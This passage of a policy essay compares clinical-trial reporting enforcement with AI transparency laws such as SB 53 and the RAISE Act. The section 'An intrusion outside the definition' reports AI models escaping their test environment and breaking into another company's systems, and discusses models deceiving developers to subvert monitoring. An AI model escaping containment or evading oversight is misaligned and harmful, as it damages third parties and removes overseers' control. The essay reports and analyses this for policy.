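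By March 2019 it had passed $2 billion. Sponsors had reported about 61 percent of the 2,726 trials that were due, and more than 1,000 were overdue. The site still runs, and the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* gives November 3, 2026 as the date of its latest data.

The European tracker uses the older register and refreshes its data monthly. Its software treats results as due one year after the latest end date in a trial's records, plus four weeks for posting. In data that the Bennett Institute collected from May 2, 2026, results were due for any trial that had ended before April 4, 2025. If the end date is missing, or one country still lists the trial as running after the whole trial has supposedly ended, the software labels the entry "inconsistent data" and does not count it as due. The site ranks sponsors in a table that initially shows only those with at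 least 50 trials, and visitors can search for the rest. The team also has to track mergers, because a company that absorbs another takes over its unreported trials.

In November 2021 the European tracker showed results for 76.5 percent of trials that had verifiably ended. DeVito and Goldacre thought the true rate was lower, because trials registered in one country had much worse reporting than trials registered elsewhere, and the calculation excluded many of them for lack of a usable end date.

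Most of the trackers' other known errors also make compliance look better or leave overdue trials off the list. For its first year, the American tracker skipped older trials whose entries named no location. The team then found it could identify many of them from the FDA-regulated field, which some sponsors had filled in voluntarily, and added around 300 trials. In February 2020 a federal court extended the reporting duty to more of the trials run between 2007 and 2017. The tracker did not reflect this ruling in late 2020, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

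The tracker can also wrongly list a trial as overdue when it never started and has no results to report, because the older European register has no reliable way to mark such trials. This is unfair to the sponsor, who can usually fix it by uploading a statement. The Oxford team chose to miss some overdue trials to avoid false accusations, which is sensible for a website that publicly names universities and companies.

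### Whether the trackers changed behavior

Some institutions acted because a tracker had named them. Imperial College London updated its record within days of the American tracker's launch, The Scientist reported in February 2018. An earlier version of the site had shown that the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute had left more than 60 percent of its trials unreported. Staff reminded the researchers, ran workshops and added a question about results to the form that closes a study. For many of the researchers, the tracker was mostly a reminder. Kelly Cobey, who worked at the institute, said they had not known that they were supposed to post anything.

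The tracker's founders and users chose which stories to tell, and the totals are less encouraging. When the American tracker opened, sponsors had posted results for 105 of 117 qualifying trials, or 90 percent. A year later the rate was about 61 percent. The first group was small and probably unusual, so the fall doesn't mean that sponsors got worse, but publicity did not keep the rate near 90 percent.

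The evidence from Europe is better. The reporting rate on the older register rose from about half in January 2018, before the tracker's launch, to 76.5 percent in November 2021. British universities improved quickly after late 2018. But *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, 89.8 percent of 1,634 finished trials from such universities had no results on the American registry. The universities had improved their reporting on the register where outsiders ranked them, but had mostly neglected the American one.

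The tracker may not explain all of the difference between the two registries, because they differed in other ways too. European guidelines required results for the trials on the European register, while American law covered only four of the 1,634. A parliamentary committee was pressing British universities about the European register in particular, and regulators were sending reminders to sponsors. Some of the trials may also have been on both registries. The study of the thirty universities credits all these pressures together, and mentions the tracker partly because it helped universities find their own missing results.

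The trackers probably help disorganized sponsors by showing them which trials are overdue, and this matters a good deal if neglect causes most of the missing results. They also give journalists, members of parliament and campaigners a number to cite. There is much less reason to think that a ranking alone would get a sponsor to publish a result it had decided to hide.

### What an AI tracker would have to work with

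The same steps are possible for the records that SB 53 requires, but there is no list to start from. The table compares the American trial tracker with a hypothetical one for California.

| Step | Trials under FDAAA | Frontier models under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| List the candidates | Download ClinicalTrials.gov | Collect announcements and developers' web pages |
| Decide which ones the law covers | Infer it from phase, product and location | Estimate the computing power used in training |
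| Compute the due date | One year after primary completion | Day of release, or 30 days after a material change to a framework |
| Adjust for extensions | Look for a delay certificate | None for these public records |
| Look for the record | Check the trial's registry entry | Check the developer's website |

Tracking who owes what is in some ways easier for AI developers than for clinical trials. A transparency report is due the day a model is publicly released, so anyone can see when one is due. There are also few developers of this size, so one person with a spreadsheet could probably follow them all. Researchers have built trackers from scattered sources before. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers*, for example, combined automated data collection with manual searches. An AI tracker would also have to save copies of each framework, because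 the act requires developers to publish changed versions but sets up no official archive. ClinicalTrials.gov, by contrast, keeps a public history of changes to each entry.

It is harder to tell which models the law covers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), which reproduces the law's text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. Developers seldom publish how many operations they used. There is little doubt that the largest companies' flagship models exceed the threshold, but their smaller or cheaper models might or might not. Developers know which of their models are covered, much as ClinicalTrials.gov's staff know which trials are covered by the reporting law, but the public doesn't. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California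 faces in implementing it.

The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Among other things, the department must consider how far people other than the developer can verify whether a model or company is covered. Requiring developers to publish an approximate figure for training compute, or just to state whether a model is a frontier model, would remove most of the doubt with little burden on them.

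A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and companies often adjust a model without changing its name. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the company writes part of the test for its own duty. One developer could report every noticeable update, while another reports only when it launches a model under a new name. Both might be complying, and a tracker that counted missing reports would find none for either.

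What counts as a "material modification" of a framework is similarly open to interpretation. An outsider can compare two saved copies to find every change in wording, then argue about whether the changes are material. But if the company changes how it applies the framework without changing the text, comparing copies won't reveal it.

The biggest difference from trials is when the first public record appears. The sponsor of a covered trial must register it as well as report its results. The registry entry remains even if the drug fails and the company loses interest, which is why people can notice missing results. No law creates a comparable public record when a developer begins to train or test an AI model. If the developer tests a model and then shelves it, or uses it only internally, no public record shows that anything is missing.

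A tracker can therefore count missing reports on known releases, but not unpublished decisions to hold a model back or restrict it. Counting those would require a list of models under development, or at least of the points at which a developer must make a formal decision about each one. The start of training is a natural trigger for listing a model, because under the act a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, before it has released anything. But the act doesn't require the company to tell the public that it has started.

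### What registration in New York adds

New York has opened registration for large frontier developers before the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Registration should settle which companies acknowledge that they owe records, which outsiders would otherwise have to infer from estimates of revenue and computing power. If the state makes the register public, people will also be able to see when a company that should have registered hasn't.

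A register of companies doesn't list their models, just as a list of drug companies doesn't list their trials. People running a tracker could use it to decide which websites to watch, but they would still have to find the releases themselves and guess at the rest. The state office that administers the act could use its power to make regulations to ask registered developers for a list of covered models. That would be the easiest large improvement available, and it would not require developers to publish anything about how their models work.

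### An intrusion outside the definition

Coverage rules also determine which events a developer must report. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said this did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

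SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Two of the four kinds of incident count only if they cause death or bodily injury. These are loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behavior). A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The act defines such a risk as the possibility that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

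The remaining kind does not require anyone to be harmed. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI system carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. An intrusion of this sort is thus close to what the legislators were worried about, but it can still fall outside the reporting duty if nobody is hurt and the damage is well below a billion dollars. Only the clause on deception could then apply. Someone would have to decide whether the models deceived OpenAI or simply got through a weak barrier, whether the test was meant to provoke such an escape, and whether the event showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes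 that judgment first and has most of the evidence.

Other parts of the act did not help either, because an internal test triggers no transparency report and the summaries of internal-use risks are confidential. American trial law has a similar gap. Its duty to report results does not apply to phase 1 trials, in which researchers first test many drugs in people.

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August OpenAI asked for the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Its proposal would apply to conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information, with no minimum number of injuries or dollar amount. Developers would also have to monitor their models for such conduct.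 This matters because the current 15-day period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never discover them.

A wider definition would mainly give the state more information. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public would not have received the report even if the intrusion had qualified. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. It may show how many incidents the office reviewed, but outsiders will not be able to tell from it whether a particular company reported.

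### Who watches AI developers now

Existing outside monitoring is closer to a watchdog's case-by-case work than to an automated tracker. The Midas Project checks AI companies' releases against what the companies have committed to publish. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's September 2026 allegation that OpenAI had released models without promised risk assessments.

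A large developer's published framework states what the company will assess, so when a model comes out, anyone can check the transparency report for each promised assessment. This method is better than the trial trackers in one respect, because a human reader can notice when a document exists but lacks an essential part. It also takes more judgment, because two honest readers may disagree about whether one sentence in a long report counts as a summary of an assessment.

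A watchdog cannot tell from the published documents whether a company carried out an assessment as described, or what the company left out of a summary. It also cannot see how the company uses an unreleased model. If it learns of a critical safety incident by other means, SB 53 allows it, like any member of the public, to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

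## Penalties and how rarely they are imposed

Outsiders can sometimes see that a required record is missing, but only an authority can punish whoever failed to publish it. In 2007, FDAAA gave the FDA the power to fine sponsors for missing trial results, and by July 2026 the agency had never used it. The new AI laws also depend on an authority choosing to enforce them, and most of the FDA's reasons for not imposing fines would apply to other regulators too.

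### From a reminder to a fine

The FDA's *Civil Money Penalties Relating to the ClinicalTrials.gov Data Bank* (2020) sets out the procedure. When staff suspect that a sponsor has broken the reporting rules, they normally send a Pre-Notice, a letter describing the suspected violation and asking the sponsor to address it within 30 days. The agency then reviews the trial again. If it finds a violation, it must issue a Notice of Noncompliance, which it posts on its website and sends to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH then marks the trial's registry entry. The sponsor has another 30 days to correct the violation before daily fines can begin.

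In March 2026 the FDA added a step before the Pre-Notice by sending reminders about more than 3,000 trials. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the reminders as an extra chance to comply before the agency considers regulatory action. A sponsor can therefore miss its deadline and still receive a reminder, a Pre-Notice and a Notice before it risks a daily fine.

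Under the statute, a sponsor can owe up to $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding, and up to $10,000 more for each day that a violation continues after the 30 days. Both maximums rise with inflation every year, but the calculations below use the unadjusted figures. A sponsor that ignored a Notice for a year after the 30 days ran out could owe up to $3.66 million. The agency has to consider the violator's ability to pay, past violations and degree of fault, so a small hospital would probably pay far less.

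To collect a penalty, the agency must file a complaint, and the sponsor then has 30 days to pay or contest it. If the sponsor contests it, the two sides exchange exhibits and written testimony, and an administrative law judge decides, sometimes after an oral hearing. Either side can appeal to a board in the health department, and a sponsor that loses there can go to a federal appeals court. The agency can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution.

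### How far cases have gone

*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, by two lawyers, Wicks and Clissold (2026), reports that the FDA issued 232 Pre-Notices between 2013 and late April 2026. That is far fewer than the 3,000 trials in the March reminders. A records request by Reshma Ramachandran of Yale and colleagues turned up 58 Pre-Notices up to April 2021, according to Craven (2021) in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*. The FDA sent them in two waves, one in 2013 and 2014 and another that began in 2020. None went to a federal agency, even though the NIH sponsors trials. Subtracting these 58 from the 232 leaves 174 for the next five years, or about 35 a year.

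Few of these cases led to a Notice of Noncompliance. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table listed eight notices in July 2026, the first from April 2021. Five went to companies, two to individual doctors and one to a foundation. The table names no university and none of the largest drug companies. The column for fine amounts is blank in all eight rows.

Six rows list a response letter dated 108 to 304 days after the Notice. Those dates are well past the 30 days, but they don't prove that these sponsors had become liable for daily fines, because the table doesn't show when each sponsor submitted its results.

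The FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). Duchesnay had already received a Pre-Notice in March, so its October letter was presumably a formal Notice. If both letters were formal Notices, the FDA has now issued ten. There is still no public sign of a fine.

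The first case shows how slowly the procedure can move. Acceleron Pharma completed a trial in June 2017, and its results were due about a year later. The FDA sent a Pre-Notice in July 2020, two years after that deadline. Craven reports that Acceleron ignored it. The FDA sent the Notice nine months after the Pre-Notice. Long delays before the first warning seem to be common. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) obtained e-mails from the FDA to other late sponsors and found the same pattern.

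Duchesnay, which had tested a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnant adolescents, is an odder case. According to the FDA letter of March 17, 2026, the company had entered results in the registry's submission system by June 2022 but never completed the submission. It doesn't seem to have been hiding the results, since it had already entered them. But it left the submission unfinished for almost four years, and had apparently still not satisfied the agency seven months after a formal warning.

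### Why the FDA has not fined anyone

In February 2023, UAEM forced the FDA to explain itself by filing a citizen petition, a formal request that the agency has to answer. The petition asked for at least 250 Pre-Notices a year, more than the FDA has sent in total since 2013. It also asked for fines on sponsors that ignored a Notice, new guidance giving priority to NIH-funded trials of approved products, and a public list of Pre-Notices.

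The petitioners got the list in December 2023, when the agency posted all its earlier Pre-Notices and promised to add new ones every quarter. In its formal answer the following February, the FDA (2024) refused to commit to a specific number of letters, to replace its guidance or to impose fines.

On fines, it first cited *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision under which the choice to enforce generally lies in an agency's "absolute discretion". The decision explains why nobody can compel the FDA to fine a sponsor, but it is not an argument against fining one.

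Penalties are rare partly for practical reasons. In a penalty case, the agency has to prove the violation on the balance of the evidence, find witnesses and defend the result through two levels of appeal. Its compliance staff is limited and has other work, such as assessing inspection reports on how sponsors ran their trials. Because no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, staff also have to check each suspected violation by hand, which adds work to every case.

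The agency mainly argued that warnings are enough. Most sponsors corrected the problem after a Pre-Notice, and all five Notices issued by December 2023 had led to a resolution. If a sponsor posts its results after a letter, a fine would punish it without producing more information, so a regulator that mainly wants the information might reasonably stop there. But most sponsors with overdue trials had never received a letter, so this reasoning supports sending more of them, which the agency also declined to promise.

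The FDA also pointed to more than 430 inspections since 2017, which found few violations of the reporting rules. These inspections are poor evidence about sponsors in general because the agency usually inspects in connection with an application or a complaint, so the sponsors it visits are often applicants with good reason to keep their records in order. The agency's 2026 analysis of overdue trials found far more missing results.

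The agency closed a few cases without getting any trial results because the companies no longer existed and so could not be fined.

Sponsors also face two sanctions that need no penalty case. The NIH can withhold grant money from an institution that has not reported its other trials, according to UAEM. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* notes that a company applying to market certain products must certify that it has met the reporting rules. Knowingly making a false certification is itself a violation. Universities depend on grants and drug companies on approvals, so either sanction could cost them more than the fine. But officials have to enforce these sanctions too, and no federal agency has received a Pre-Notice, so there is little sign that the government has been strict with itself.

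### Fines in Europe

European regulators got comparable powers much later. By 2022, regulators in seven major EU countries could fine sponsors up to €250,000 for failing to publish drug trial results, according to TranspariMED's *New report flags gaps in clinical trial regulations across Europe* (2022). The powers cover only trials that began after January 2022, which excludes all earlier overdue trials, including 3,055 whose results were missing when the report appeared.

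It is unclear whether any regulator has imposed such a fine. TranspariMED did not expect the first violations until 2023 or 2024, because a trial can run for years and the sponsor then has another year to report. It also warned that imposing fines would probably take up a lot of regulators' time, which is much the same problem the FDA described.

Enforcement varied by country before the fines existed. In 2022, regulators in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands were prompting sponsors to report old trials, while those in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden seemed to be doing little or nothing. A new power to fine is unlikely to change much in a country whose regulator had not been sending reminders, since a reminder takes far less work than a penalty case.

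### When a penalty is large enough to matter

A simple model helps to separate the size of a fine from its likelihood. Let *C* be what it costs a sponsor to publish, including staff time and any commercial harm from the findings. Let *p* be the chance of a penalty for not publishing, *F* the size of that penalty, and *R* the expected loss of reputation. A sponsor that cares only about money will publish if

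*C* < *pF* + *R*.

Suppose, for illustration, that preparing an ordinary trial's results takes $5,000 of staff time. The FDA issued eight Notices in the five years to April 2026, or 1.6 a year. With about 3,000 trials overdue, the yearly chance that a given trial receives a Notice is roughly one in 1,900. If every Notice led to a full year of maximum fines, or $3.66 million, the expected penalty would be about $1,950, which is less than the cost of publishing. The true expected penalty is lower, since no Notice has led to a fine.

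These numbers are rough. The count of 3,000 comes from 2026, may include some trials that the law doesn't cover, and may have been different in earlier years. The agency gives priority to some kinds of trials, such as those that enroll children or test unapproved drugs for serious diseases, so their sponsors face a higher risk than average.

The grace period weakens the penalty further. Daily fines begin only 30 days after a Notice, so a sponsor can avoid them by waiting for a letter and then publishing. If *q* is the chance of a letter and *R* is any harm to the sponsor's reputation, waiting costs *qC* + *R*, while publishing on time costs *C*. Neither amount depends on the fine. At 35 Pre-Notices a year for 3,000 overdue trials, *q* is about 1.2 percent, and a year's wait costs the sponsor in the example about $60 plus *R*. Even if Congress raised the daily fine to $1 million, this sponsor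 would do better to wait. More letters, or a fine that began the day after the deadline, would change its calculation.

The size of the fine does matter for a sponsor that wants to hide a result. If publishing a failed trial would cut a company's value by $50 million, the company could pay the maximum daily fine for almost 14 years before the total exceeded that loss. An injunction or a prosecution would be a more serious threat to such a company.

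Sponsors have nevertheless posted results for about 70 percent of the trials that the FDA counted as due. Fines can't explain this, because hardly any sponsor has come close to being fined. Most sponsors presumably publish because they worry about their reputation or their dealings with the FDA and the NIH, or because the law requires it and they have staff to do it. The model leaves out that last motive, which is probably common.

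### What AI developers could have to pay

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them, so the act sets no fine if they don't.

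The clause is stricter about timing than the trial law because it has no Pre-Notice and no 30-day period for correction. A large developer that releases a model without a transparency report has broken the law on the day of release, and the state could sue the next day. The state might well give a warning before seeking a penalty, but the developer can't count on one.

SB 53's penalty clause is weaker against long delays. Fines for trial reporting violations grow every day, while SB 53 sets a maximum "per violation" and doesn't define how to count violations. If a missing report counts as one violation however long it stays missing, the developer can be fined at most $1 million for it. A court might count more than one violation if, for instance, the developer also broke a promise in its framework and then made a misleading statement about it.

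New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones from January 2027. The legislature originally set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster, and cut them when it brought the law closer to California's.

The European Union's fines are much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaches of the Act, not of the voluntary code of practice. Because the code reserves the full reports for the AI Office, the largest fines in the field also do little to make full decision logs public.

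Suppose a developer facing these penalties has $20 billion in annual revenue. If it has already assessed a model's risks, writing up a summary might cost $200,000. If it hasn't, it may have to delay the release to do the assessment. A two-week delay would cost $70 million, at $5 million a day in lost sales. The table shows how likely a maximum fine would have to be to outweigh each cost, ignoring any effect on reputation. The revenue and both costs are assumptions.

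| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Chance needed if publishing costs $200,000 | Chance needed if publishing costs $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 20% | Even a certain fine is too small |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 20% | Even a certain fine is too small |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 7% | Even a certain fine is too small |
| EU AI Act | $600 million (3% of revenue) | 0.03% | 12% |

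The state fines could thus persuade a developer to write up work it has already done, if it thinks the state is fairly likely to sue, but they could not persuade it to delay an important release. For this developer, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. The developer might also fear that publishing a bad result would bring lawsuits or stricter laws, which could cost more than any delay.

Reputation probably matters more than the state fines. There are few large frontier developers and reporters follow all of them, so a state lawsuit over a missing safety report would be national news, while overdue trial results at a regional hospital almost never are. But reputation gives developers a reason to file only the records whose absence people can notice. For the confidential summaries of internal-use risks, *R* is close to zero unless an insider talks.

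### Who would enforce the AI laws

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries, but it can't fine anyone. AGORA's text of the act creates no inspectors, sets aside no enforcement staff and gives neither office a specific power to enter a developer's premises or demand its test results, so the Attorney General would have to rely on general powers of investigation. If developers redact anything, they must keep the unredacted version for five years, which would help in a lawsuit.

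New York's Attorney General will seek the penalties in that state. New York will also have some money for oversight, because the final RAISE Act charges large developers assessments to fund it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In the European Union, the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and can evaluate a model itself, which makes it the best equipped of the three enforcers.

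The FDA has inspectors, confidential files on many of the trials and software that searches for overdue results, yet it issued only eight Notices in five years. On paper, California has less to work with. It may still do more than the FDA, because its Attorney General has only a handful of companies to watch, while the FDA has thousands of overdue trials to sort through. The Attorney General is also elected and might gain from suing a large AI company. But a lawsuit would be slow and expensive, and the defendants could afford excellent lawyers.

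### Whether anyone could prove a violation

It is easy to prove that a report is missing, but not that one is false or selective. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance". It says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases. It also points out that a company could write a framework that promises almost nothing, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version.

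The legislators had considered independent third-party audits as a remedy. The version of the bill in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) had a section on them, but the act that passed does not. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and the auditors' findings may also help California, because the same companies will have to produce nearly the same documents in both states.

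The act does give some employees ways to expose a violation. If employees who work on critical safety risks have reasonable cause to believe that their developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General or use a contract to silence them. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and report to their directors every quarter.

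Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large ones may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A large developer that invents an assessment, or reports only the reassuring parts of one, therefore risks a penalty for the statement as well as for the breach. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith will protect honest mistakes and probably some self-serving ones.

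Together these provisions address deliberate deception fairly well. A company that falsifies a risk assessment needs the people who carried it out to stay silent, and the act protects those people if they speak. The provisions are also the only realistic way for anyone outside the state government to learn that a confidential summary never arrived. They work less well against neglect, which seems to explain most missing trial results. If a test never took place because everyone was busy, or a summary is thin because nobody had time to improve it, employees may not see a violation worth risking a career to report. An auditor checking a list of required documents would notice such gaps without anyone coming forward.

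Whistleblowers also have less protection in New York, because the final RAISE Act left out the whistleblower provisions as well as the audits. Staff at a developer covered by both states' laws can still report a catastrophic danger or a breach of California's law to California's Attorney General.

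## Empty documents and redactions

Reminders, trackers and fines mostly apply when a record is missing. A sponsor that uploads an almost empty file will usually avoid all three.

### What the empty documents contained

In the 2026 study of CTIS, one in four of the posted scientific documents (47 of 187) lacked participant numbers or data for a main outcome. According to Health Action International, some documents stated that nobody had ever analysed the results, or that the analysis was still under way. Others described the outcomes vaguely, or hid the data on key outcomes or on the groups in the trial. Some did not make clear whether the trial had enrolled anyone.

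The documents probably lacked results for different reasons. A team that reports an unfinished analysis is late and admits it, while a sponsor that redacts its main outcome has the result and chose to withhold it. The study's published summaries don't give the number of documents of each kind. Neglect seems likely to explain many of them, since a sponsor trying to deceive readers could easily have written something more convincing.

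CTIS makes such documents possible because it accepts free-form PDFs. Citeline explains that the law lists what a summary must contain, but there is no template and the system does not check the contents. The public sees the first version a sponsor uploads. According to Bruckner, researchers could upload "literally any junk in PDF format" because regulators never looked inside. When Citeline wrote in 2026, no regulator had punished a sponsor for failing to report on CTIS, let alone for reporting badly.

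In June 2026 health groups asked the regulators to start checking the posted documents. The reply, the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), calls the quality of results "a shared responsibility" of the member states, the European Commission and the agency. The regulators offered better guidance and a campaign about submitting high-quality data, but did not promise to read the documents. In November, Bruckner still saw no sign that they were reading them. If a quarter of the posted documents still lack basic data, only about two thirds of due trials have usable results, though the agency counts more than 90 percent as reported.

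### Forms and reviewers in the American registry

*Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the web forms that sponsors fill in to report to ClinicalTrials.gov. Symbols mark the required fields, and menus limit the answers to some questions. Software checks the entries and displays warnings at four levels of severity. The sponsor can submit the record only after resolving every error, and a member of the National Library of Medicine's staff then reviews it by hand.

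A paragraph saying the treatment went well would not get through this process, because it would leave the required outcome tables empty. Staff check that entries are "clear and informative", according to *About the Results Database*, an archived page from the registry. They don't have the trial's raw data, so a sponsor could still avoid reporting a true number by entering a false one, while a sponsor in Europe could simply leave the number out.

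Structured results are also much easier to study in bulk. *Aggregating and analysing clinical trials data from multiple public registers* presents software that collects results from ClinicalTrials.gov and can plot how often trials reported statistically significant findings. The software cannot do this for CTIS, which has no structured results. Adda and colleagues' test for missing results in the American registry needed comparable figures from thousands of trials. Repeating it in Europe would require someone to read and retype thousands of PDFs.

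The American review delays publication. If staff find problems during the 30-day review, they return the record with comments and suggested solutions, according to CU Anschutz's *How long will it take for my study to be posted publicly* (2021), a guide for researchers at a Colorado medical campus. For covered trials whose sponsors submitted results on or after January 1, 2020, the registry posts the results within 30 days even if the problems remain. The sponsor then has 25 days to make corrections, according to the protocol for *Non-invasive Auricular Vagus nerve stimulation for Subarachnoid Hemorrhage (NAVSaH)*, which restates the federal rule. If both use all their time, the public can read a flawed version on day 30 and a corrected one around day 55.

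A month of review adds little to a one-year deadline, but it would be a larger problem for an AI developer's transparency report, which is due when the model is released and is most useful in the first weeks. Review before publication would delay either the report or the model. It would suit AI better to follow the registry's current practice, which is to post results on schedule, even if they are flawed, and correct them afterward.

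Europe may move closer to the American system. The European Medicines Agency plans to require results in a structured numerical format, but by May 2026 it had not announced a date or said whether anyone would check the numbers.

### What a sponsor may withhold

European law lists four grounds for keeping trial information secret, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023). Two protect regulators' confidential discussions of an application and their supervision of trials. The other two protect personal data and commercially confidential information, and are the usual reasons for redaction.

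Guidance for CTIS users from ACT EU, a joint programme of the European Commission and medicines regulators, defines commercially confidential information as information that isn't already public and whose disclosure could undermine someone's "legitimate economic interest or competitive position". The sponsor applies this test itself. It uploads a redacted version for the public and, where regulators need the hidden parts, a full version for them. Regulators may ask why a redaction is necessary, and the sponsor should be able to show them. But the sponsor doesn't have to highlight the confidential passages in the full version, so an official who wants to review the redactions has to compare the two documents.

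The definition is broad enough to tempt sponsors to redact bad results, which can hurt their economic interests, but several rules limit this. Officials can publish confidential information if there is an overriding public interest, although the agency expects this only in exceptional circumstances. Sponsors cannot redact CTIS's structured fields, which include the trial's planned outcomes. Once the procedure for approving a medicine has ended, the full clinical study report should in principle no longer count as confidential. The American rule is clearer. Sponsors may black out trade secrets in the protocol and statistical plan they upload, but not information the rule requires them to report elsewhere, such as the outcome tables.

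*Redactions in protocols for drug trials*, by Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche, examined protocols for company-sponsored trials that a Danish ethics committee had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. Through a freedom of information request, the researchers received 17 redacted protocols and nine without redactions. The hidden passages included the definitions of patient outcomes, the methods for detecting and analysing adverse events, and the sponsor's access to data while the trial was running, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed*. Gøtzsche said the team "could not identify any legitimate rationale" for the redactions.

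Readers need these passages to check whether a company changed its plans after seeing the data. A company's definition of an outcome is also rarely much of a trade secret, because other companies test similar drugs on similar patients. The sample was small and came from one country, and Gøtzsche has long criticised the drug industry. But Gillies O'Bryan-Tear, a doctor who works part-time in the industry, told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that "no ethical assessment could be made under those conditions".

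Similar complaints followed the launch of CTIS. Pink Sheet's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* reported that some sponsors had redacted full pages, and that critics saw too little "push back" from member states. It also found that companies were more careful than universities to remove confidential material before publication. Companies have the best reporting rates, but if their documents also have more gaps, those rates may somewhat overstate how much they disclose.

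Until June 2024, sponsors could also ask to defer publication of some documents, although the rules at the launch of CTIS covered nearly the whole application file for a trial. The length of the delay depended on the type of trial. For some types, the public might have to wait for the protocol until seven years after the trial ended, unless the sponsor submitted its results sooner.

The European Medicines Agency adopted new rules in October 2023 and applied them the following June. The rules abolished these deferrals and cut the number of documents that become public. The registry now publishes protocols for most trials beyond phase I when regulators decide on the application. It never publishes some other documents, including the investigator's brochure, which summarises what is known about the drug, and sponsors' answers to regulators' questions. For phase I trials that enrol only adults,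 the registry still waits until 30 months after the trial ends to publish the protocol and most of the structured data.

This was a reasonable trade. The agency acknowledged that heavily redacted documents are "of limited utility" to patients and others, and a protocol published before the results is more useful than a larger file published years later. The remaining delay is also harder to abuse because it applies to every trial of the same type, so a sponsor can't choose a longer one for a trial that worries it.

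### Why silence does not give a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies will disclose what they know even if no law requires it. Suppose AI developers test their models for some danger and score each from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models. Equal numbers of models score 90, 70, 50 and 30. If no developer publishes its score, readers will assume that each model scored the average, 60.

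Developers with a 90 or a 70 would then gain by publishing. Once they do, readers know that the silent developers scored 50 or 30 and assume an average of 40, so developers with a 50 publish too. Only those with a 30 are left, and they gain nothing by hiding their score because readers correctly assume that silence means 30.

The argument depends on readers knowing that a silent developer could have published. Suppose 40 of 100 developers have a real security reason to redact the score, with ten at each of the four scores. The other 60, with 15 at each score, could publish safely, but they can also redact and give the same reason. Readers know these proportions but can't tell which redactions are justified.

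The developers with a 90 or a 70 and no security reason will publish. Those with a 50 or a 30 will redact. Readers then see 70 redacted reports. The 40 justified ones average 60, the 15 with a 50 and the 15 with a 30 bring the average down, and the result is

(40 × 60 + 15 × 50 + 15 × 30) ÷ 70 ≈ 51.

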